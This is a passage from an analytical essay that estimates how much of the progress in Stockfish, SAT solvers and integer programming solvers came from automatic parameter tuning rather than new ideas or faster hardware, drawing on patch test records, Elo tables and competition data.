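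Tuning a default configuration once benefits everyone who uses the solver. Suppose retuning the new code in the four-version example takes 125 hours of processor time, as much as each main ParamILS test. Retuning saves 30 seconds per run, so it takes 15,000 runs to recover that time. Users of a popular solver might together reach that number quickly, but someone with a single problem to solve never would.

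### Christiano's proposal for chess

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to separate the sources of progress in chess. He distinguished better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one:

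1. The old engine runs on a computer from its own time. How little computing power does the new engine need to beat it?
2. The new engine runs on a modern computer. How much computing power does the old engine need to beat it?

He illustrated this with made-up figures in which the new engine might need only 1% of the old computer's power, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the modern computer's power. The first match would then show a 100-fold improvement at the task the old engine was designed for. The second would show a 10,000-fold improvement, which also includes the new engine's adaptation to modern computers. Adaptation would account for a factor of 100, or half of the 10,000-fold gain on a log scale.

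This is the same difficulty as in the four-version example, with hardware in place of tuning. In the comments, a reader who had run related experiments suggested testing a 1997 engine and a 2021 engine, each on a 1997 PC and a 2021 PC, which would cover all four combinations.

Christiano also preferred to exclude knowledge that took more computing power to produce than the old engine's developers had available, or at least to measure its influence. His examples were opening books, tables of solved endgames and "learned heuristics", including those that came from playing or observing huge numbers of games. Otherwise, the results could greatly overstate what human research achieves.

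He did not mention parameter tuning by name, but constants from SPSA and evaluation weights fitted to millions of positions match his description. They are much harder to remove than an opening book, which the tester can switch off, because an engine needs a value for every constant and nobody knows which values its developers would have chosen without the games. Christiano planned to use a version of Stockfish from before August 2020, when it gained a neural network. That avoids the network's millions of fitted weights, but the older handwritten evaluation also contained tuned values, including some from the 2-million-game run in 2018.

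Another reader argued that neural networks undermine the experiment. The strongest engines rely on networks that nobody could practically have trained on 20-year-old computers, although the basic algorithms are old. On this view, much of the apparent progress in software comes from better hardware.

Christiano wanted to forecast how much AI software would improve if companies greatly increased their research effort, especially by using AI systems to do the research. If most past software gains came from ideas, many more researchers might speed up progress even without many more computers. If most came from automatic search, the number of available computers would limit progress, and extra researchers would help less. Treating the results of search as human ideas would therefore make forecasts of research-driven progress too high. One reader objected that chess is a poor guide to AI in general,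 because people choose it for its long and unusually steady progress. Christiano agreed that chess is not the most relevant field, but thought that similar returns to research in several fields would be some evidence about AI.

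## How large the share was in chess, SAT and integer programming, and how it changed

Studies of progress in this software usually separate the gains from faster computers from the gains from better programs, without dividing the latter into tuning and new ideas. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go and several other fields to computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimates that hardware accounts for roughly half of the progress of chess programs.

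This section's estimates of how much progress came from tuning are rough calculations that combine figures from test records, release announcements and tuning experiments.

### How self-play inflates Elo gains

Stockfish's developers measure progress by playing new versions against old ones. According to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, version 13 was 631 Elo stronger than version 3 in these tests, but only 379 Elo stronger on CCRL, a rating list that includes many other engines. On this evidence, gains measured in self-play are about 40% smaller when measured against a wider range of engines.

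Hardware's share of the improvement also depends on the scale used. The same post compares a 2013 processor with one from 2021 that was about eight times as fast. The faster processor closed 189 Elo of the gap between versions 3 and 13, which is 50% if the gap is 379 Elo and 30% if it is 631. The 30% figure is fairer because the 189 and the 631 both came from games between Stockfish versions. Hardware's share can also be measured in computing power instead of Elo. Version 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to match version 13, so software contributed five doublings and hardware three, which makes hardware's share 38%.

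The measured Elo difference between two versions also depends on the opening positions. In Stockfish's *Useful data*, version 17 beat version 14 by 164 Elo with openings that favour one side, but by only 72 with more balanced openings, which led to many more draws. The games were played at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move.

The next table compares announced gains with ratings from the Computer Chess Index (2026), an independent list that uses the same openings throughout. The figure for version 12 comes from Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

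| Versions | Announced gain | Independent, 8 s + 0.08 s | Independent, 60 s + 0.6 s | Independent, 144 s + 1.12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 11 | 50 | 29 | 61 | 47 |
| 11 → 12 | about 130 | 168 | 105 | 90 |
| 14 → 15 | 36 | 52 | 49 | 36 |
| 15 → 16 | up to 50 | 54 | 2 | 22 |
| 16 → 17 | up to 46 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 17 → 18 | up to 46 | 31 | 10 | 27 |

The gap between announced and independent gains is largest for recent versions, and self-play is only one reason for it. Stockfish's developers found version 15 to be 468 Elo stronger than version 8 in games about as fast as those used for the index, apparently with the same openings. The difference on the index is 429 Elo, only 8% less. Differences in openings and time controls may therefore explain much of the 40% reduction on CCRL.

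Correcting for the inflation matters for yearly rates. The Stockfish project put its progress between 2016 and 2021 at about 80 Elo per year, which a 40% reduction would lower to 48. Most of it cancels out in tuning's share of the total gain, provided that the inflation affects tuning and structural changes equally. A tune worth 3 Elo in a release worth 50 still contributes 6% if both numbers shrink by the same factor.

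### Patches between Stockfish 10 and 11

Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, was the last version before the engine adopted a neural network. The Stockfish project announced a gain of 50 Elo over version 10. Next Chess Move's test records describe several of the *patches* (individual code changes) that developers accepted in the 14 months between the two releases.

Three of these patches changed only values. *Dev Builds » 20190731-0735* (2019) covers a patch that changed many constants at once. In *Dev Builds » 20190821-0734* (2019), a developer adjusted the futility margins by hand to resemble values a colleague had suggested. *Dev Builds » 20191102-2019* (2019) combines new piece values with new bonuses for the squares pieces stand on.

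Two other patches changed rules. The one in *Dev Builds » 20190821-0847* (2019) made the engine search more captures at reduced depth, and the one in *Dev Builds » 20191001-2343* (2019) made it prune more when running on several processor threads. A sixth patch, in *Dev Builds » 20190823-0737* (2019), removed a constant from the futility formula. The Elo figures in the table are calculated from the published wins and losses.

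| Patch | Type | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many constants, July | Values | failed | +6.4 (two tests) |
| Futility margins, August | Values, by hand | +6.4 | +4.0 |
| Piece values and squares, November | Values | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Reduced search for captures, August | Rule | +3.3 | +1.5 |
| Pruning by number of threads, October | Rule | +2.0 (eight threads) | passed |
| Futility constant removed, August | Simplification | +0.7 | +1.5 |

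In long games, the three value changes gained a total of 12.3 Elo, with an error margin of about 4.3. That is 25% of the announced 50 Elo, with a range from 16% to 33%. A person chose the futility values, so automatic search accounts for at most the other two changes, or 8.3 Elo (17%).

These percentages cover three patches, not the whole release. Other value changes in those 14 months would raise the share. The records also give no useful upper limit, because the only rule change with a measured gain in long games is worth 1.5 Elo. The threading patch helps only users who run several threads. *Dev Builds » 20190701-1207* (2019) describes another patch, from July 2019, that coordinates the threads' work and also helps only those users.

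Softpedia's *What's new in Stockfish Chess Engine 19062709 Development* (2019), a less selective list, gives a rough idea of how common tuning patches were. It describes about 65 development versions from May 2017 to June 2019, usually with one change each. By a rough count, just over half of the changes fixed bugs, tidied the code or otherwise did not affect normal play. Of the others, about 16 added or changed a rule, 10 simplified a rule, five changed only values, and one changed both a rule and values.

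If simplifications count as neutral, value changes make up about a quarter of the remaining patches. This matches the 25% above but may be a coincidence, because the list is incomplete and gives few Elo figures, and two of the five value changes only adjusted a safety margin against losing on time. An automatic tuner produced one of the five, setting the value of each piece on each square.

In the patch that did both, a search led to a new rule. A developer ran a very large tuning run in which the value of each piece could depend on how many of them were on the board. Two other developers noticed that the tuned corrections were almost linear for every piece except pawns, so they kept a special table for pawns and built the other corrections into the existing formula.

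### Why accepted patches look better than they are

Adding up the measured gains of accepted patches overstates their total gain. When a patch passes a sequential test, its measured gain is always above the midpoint between the test's two hypotheses. If the hypotheses are 0 and 2 Elo, even a worthless patch that passes will have a measured gain above 1 Elo.

Only about one in 400 worthless patches would pass both a short and a long test. Patches with a small real gain are a bigger problem. They pass more often when they have been lucky, so their measured gains tend to be too high, especially when a test ends quickly. The futility patch passed after 20,273 long games with a measured gain of 4.0 Elo and an error margin of 2.8.

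The size of this bias in the 2019 patches is unknown. If the three value changes were worth half what the tests measured, their share of the release would fall from 25% to 12%.

Fixed-length matches do not have this bias. Next Chess Move plays each development version 20,000 times against the same earlier release. In *Dev Builds » 20230922-1726* (2023), one version from September 2023 was 56.2 Elo stronger than Stockfish 15, with an error margin of 2.3. The margin for the difference between two such versions is about 3.2 Elo, which is too wide to measure a single patch worth 2 Elo but narrow enough to check the combined gain from 20 patches.

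Stockfish's developers have also estimated the value of individual search rules, using 20,000 short games for each rule, according to *Dev Builds » 20211221-1247* (2021). Such tests measure what a rule adds to an engine that is already tuned, so the estimates tend to include part of the gain from tuning.

### Single tunes as a share of a release

SPSA tunes have separate test results, so each one can be compared with the release that included it. The table uses results from long games, except for the December 2023 tune, which helped only in very long games. The release gains for versions 10 and 13 come from Stockfish's tournament between old versions and vary with the openings. The other release gains are Stockfish's announced figures.

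| SPSA tune | Gain in Elo | Versions | Gain of the release | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 2.8 | 9 → 10 | 56 to 64 | 4–5% |
| February 2021 | 1.7 | 12 → 13 | 65 to 78 | 2–3% |
| January 2022 | 1.6 | 14 → 15 | 36 | 5% |
| December 2023 | 2.0 | 16 → 16.1 | up to 27 | 7% |
| November 2025 | 2.6 | 17 → 18 | up to 46 | 6% |

The January 2022 tune adjusted a few evaluation constants and passed its long test after 79,408 games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20220108-0744* (2022). Next Chess Move also records that the December 2023 tune began as part of a structural experiment with a second neural network. The developers then adopted the new values separately from the network, so the change looks like pure tuning.

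A release usually contains more than one tune. The developers retuned the search at least three times between November 2025 and May 2026. The last two releases before the end of that period came seven and ten months after the releases they replaced. If a typical release contains three tunes like those in the table, SPSA contributes roughly 5% to 20% of its gain. The number of tunes is an assumption, and the measured gains from individual tunes are probably too high.

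Tuning and network training overlapped in the months before Stockfish 18. A forum member replying to Jouni (2025) in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* compared two of the project's regular tests against version 17. Stockfish's single-core lead had grown from 32 to 44.8 Elo in about a month. In that time, the developers adopted a newly trained network that takes threats to pieces as inputs (*Dev Builds » 20251117-1300*, 2025), then retuned the search for it. The month's patches together produced 28% of the 46 Elo that Stockfish announced for version 18. The measured gain from the SPSA tune was about a fifth of the month's progress, but it might have been smaller without the new network.

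Improvements in speed belong to neither group. A patch in *Dev Builds » 20230922-1715* (2023) made Stockfish up to 17% faster on some processors without changing how it plays. In older tests by Stockfish's developers, a 16% speedup added 32 Elo in short games and 21 in long ones. Newer versions gain less from extra time, so the patch perhaps added 20 Elo in short games on those processors and nothing on others. A gain of 20 Elo is several times what a typical SPSA tune adds.

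### How much to credit to the neural network

Stockfish's largest single jump in playing strength came with version 12 in 2020. Its developers attribute the jump to the neural network and "associated tuning of the engine as a whole". How large tuning's share is after 2020 depends mostly on whether the network's gains are counted as tuning.

Two measurements give a range for what the network contributed to Stockfish between versions 11 and 16. In the project's tournament, version 15 was 348 to 419 Elo stronger than version 11, depending on the openings. Version 16 added up to 50 Elo, for a total gain of about 400 to 470.

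- Counted first, the network gets the jump from version 11 to version 12. This was 174 to 217 Elo in the same tournament, or 39% to 46% of the total. The figure is slightly too high because version 12 also contained other patches.
- Counted last, it gets what the engine would lose by going back to the handwritten evaluation. *SF wiki exploration* quotes the project's own estimate of about 250 Elo, from around the time when the developers deleted the old evaluation in August 2023. That is 53% to 63% of the total. It is probably too high as well, because the developers had by then spent three years adapting the search to the network.

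The network accounted for roughly 40% to 60% of the progress between these versions, and SPSA for 5% to 20%. Automatic search produced both shares if fitting the network's weights counts as tuning, but only the SPSA share if the network counts as a structural change.

Part of the network's strength comes from its design, so neither extreme is satisfactory. One example is the quick updating of its first layer after each move, which no adjustment of the weights could have replaced. When the developers switched it off, the engine became 46% slower and lost about 68 Elo in long games.

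Developers have also used SPSA on the network itself, which further blurs the categories. In June 2021, a developer used it to tune 256 weights and eight other constants in the network's output layers, according to *Dev Builds » 20210628-1931* (2021). *Dev Builds » 20241113-1935* (2024) describes a similar update of 489 weights after about 31,000 games.

### Yearly progress in SAT solving

Grace compared the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. She found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one solver could solve. For each problem, she divided the best time in the later competition by the best time in the earlier one. The organisers generated new random problems each year, so for those she compared the best times on a fairly easy and a fairly hard problem of each type. The table shows the average reduction in solving time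 per year.

| Problems | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handcrafted | 13% | 36% | 19% |
| Random, 25th percentile | 6% | 31% | 12% |
| Random, 75th percentile | 23% | 45% | 29% |

Grace's summary gives a lower figure, 5% to 15% per year depending on the type of problem, which does not match her tables. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats this figure and notes that nobody has updated it since 2013. The 2007 and 2009 competitions used the same hardware, but the 2011 competition used newer processors with more memory, which may explain a small part of the faster progress.

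The best guide to what tuning added on mixed competition problems in those years is SPEAR's 21% speedup in 2007. It gives a rough estimate for the period that Grace studied:

1. On industrial and handcrafted problems, the average time fell to 0.75 of its earlier value in the first two years and 0.41 in the next two. Multiplying these gives 0.31, a speedup of about 3.25 times in four years.
2. Suppose that developers of leading solvers gained as much from automatic tuning in those years as SPEAR did, a factor of 1.21.
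3. On a logarithmic scale, tuning's share is then ln(1.21) / ln(3.25) = 16%.

The factors of 0.75 and 0.41 were measured on different sets of problems, and the second step is an assumption. With the yearly rates in Grace's summary, the same calculation gives anything from 29% to 93%, so the estimate depends heavily on which of her figures is right. The tables are more reliable because they show the competition data behind each number.

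Even 16% may be too high, because Grace used the best time any solver had achieved on each problem, and tuning a mid-ranked solver like SPEAR may not improve that time. In the 2014 configuration challenge, tuning added only six industrial problems to the best result, even with separate settings for each problem family.

Some competition winners relied on automatic tuning, including SPEAR in the 2007 SMT competition. Results tables do not show how developers chose their default settings, so they cannot be used to calculate the percentage of winners that relied on automatic tuning.

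### Why gains on one family cannot be subtracted

ParamILS made SPEAR 500 times faster on one family of problems, while the best SAT solvers became about 3.25 times faster in four years. The two numbers measure different things, so they are not evidence that tuning was more important than everything else.

Suppose that a benchmark consists of ten families with equal weight and that tuning makes a solver 500 times faster on one of them. If the other nine do not change, the geometric mean of the speedups is 500^(1/10), or 1.86. But a competition allows only one default configuration. If the new settings make the solver half as fast on each of the other nine families, the mean speedup is

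(500 × 0.5⁹)^(1/10) ≈ 1.00,

and the whole gain disappears.

The comparisons also have different starting points. Measuring progress between two releases compares the old defaults with the new ones, while a tuning experiment compares the new defaults with better settings. The experiment therefore measures what the developers have not yet gained from tuning. A solver they have already tuned thoroughly will show little further improvement, even if tuning produced much of its earlier progress.

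Grace's data have the same weakness, though it is milder. Problems that initially took over 100 seconds became 24% faster to solve per year, compared with 9% for those that took less than a second. About 6% of the problems hardly changed, and some took longer than before. A different selection of problems would therefore have given a different rate with the same solvers.

### Version-to-version speedups in integer programming

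According to Grace, some integer programming solvers roughly doubled in speed each year when measured on modern problems and hardware. Her evidence includes Gurobi's internal tests and speedups between versions of CPLEX on 1,852 problems. She warns that people have singled out this field because its progress was fast. The figures also predate 2013, and vendors may have improved their solvers more slowly since.

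The two best available comparisons with tuning use mixed benchmarks. Miltenberger tested a single tuned configuration on Gurobi's linear programs, and APEC tuned COPT separately for each integer programming problem. A single default configuration cannot beat the best settings for each problem, so separate tuning indicates how much tuning could improve on the defaults, although APEC may have missed better settings.

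| Tuning result | Speedup | Time to gain as much at one doubling per year | Share of five years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned configuration for Gurobi | 1.14 | 2.3 months | 4% |
| Separate settings for each problem in COPT | 1.58 | 8 months | 13% |

The speedups are measured, but the last two columns combine different solvers, years and types of problem. They also include only one round of tuning by the vendor, although each new version brings new parameters and vendors can retune every time.

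The share is much larger if progress has slowed. At an illustrative rate of 20% per year instead of 100%, a 1.58-fold speedup would equal two and a half years of progress. Neither rate shows how much vendors have already gained by tuning.

### From hand tuning to code search

The largest jumps in SAT solving came before automatic configurators, so automatic search contributed essentially nothing to them. Grace reproduces a comparison by João Marques-Silva in which a 1994 solver, POSIT, needed 310.93 seconds for a circuit problem and GRASP, from 1996, needed 0.02 seconds. GRASP learned clauses from conflicts, as modern solvers do. Marques-Silva chose the problems to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware he used, but a difference between computers could not plausibly explain a factor of about 15,000. Developers chose parameter values by hand, and the effect of those choices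 is unknown.

From the mid-2000s, automatic tuning became a regular source of improvement. For chess, the best early figure is Kiiski's estimate that SPSA made Stockfish 40 to 70 Elo stronger, or 24 to 42 after the 40% reduction to correct for self-play. In the late 2010s, changes to parameter values probably produced between an eighth and a third of Stockfish's progress, though people chose some of those values by hand. For SAT solvers, the estimated share of 16% around 2010 is much less certain. The share had clearly risen from almost zero, but structural changes still accounted for most of the measured progress.

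Neural networks changed automatic search's share of progress in chess from 2020, but not in SAT or integer programming. If fitting the network's weights counts as automatic search, its share of Stockfish's progress rose from perhaps a fifth to half or more. Each SPSA tune contributed a few percent of a release's progress both before and after 2020, with no clear trend.

Since 2025, language models have also searched for structural changes. One such search produced the winner of the 2025 SAT Competition's main track, but the 2026 winner succeeded at least partly because of a symmetry tool that people had designed. Two competitions are too few to show a trend.

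The table shows the computing time for some of these efforts. One processor year is a single processor core running for a year.

| Effort | Date | Processor years |
|---|---|---|
| ParamILS, one of the main test tasks | 2009 | 0.014 |
| All tests in Fishtest's early years | from 2013 | over 600 |
| Tuning for the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge | 2014 | 8 |
| One SPSA tune of Stockfish's search | 2023 | about 0.5 |
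| SATLUTION's test runs | 2025 | 10 |
| Testing specialised solvers for 189 families | 2026 | over 5 |

The figure of 600 years of processor time for Fishtest comes from *Stockfish Progression*, which reports over 15,000 tests, an average of about 15 days each. Most of these tests were used to evaluate people's ideas, so not all of that time went to tuning. The figure for the SPSA tune assumes that games last 60 moves per side and that the engines use all their time.

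For network training, the amount of data is known. Linscott's experiments in 2020 used 2 billion positions, while Stockfish 18's training system can handle over 100 billion and Stockfish 19 used hundreds of billions. Another engine, Leela Chess Zero, supplied the scores for these positions, and its own network was also trained automatically, so Stockfish's evaluation depends on more computing power than its own developers used.
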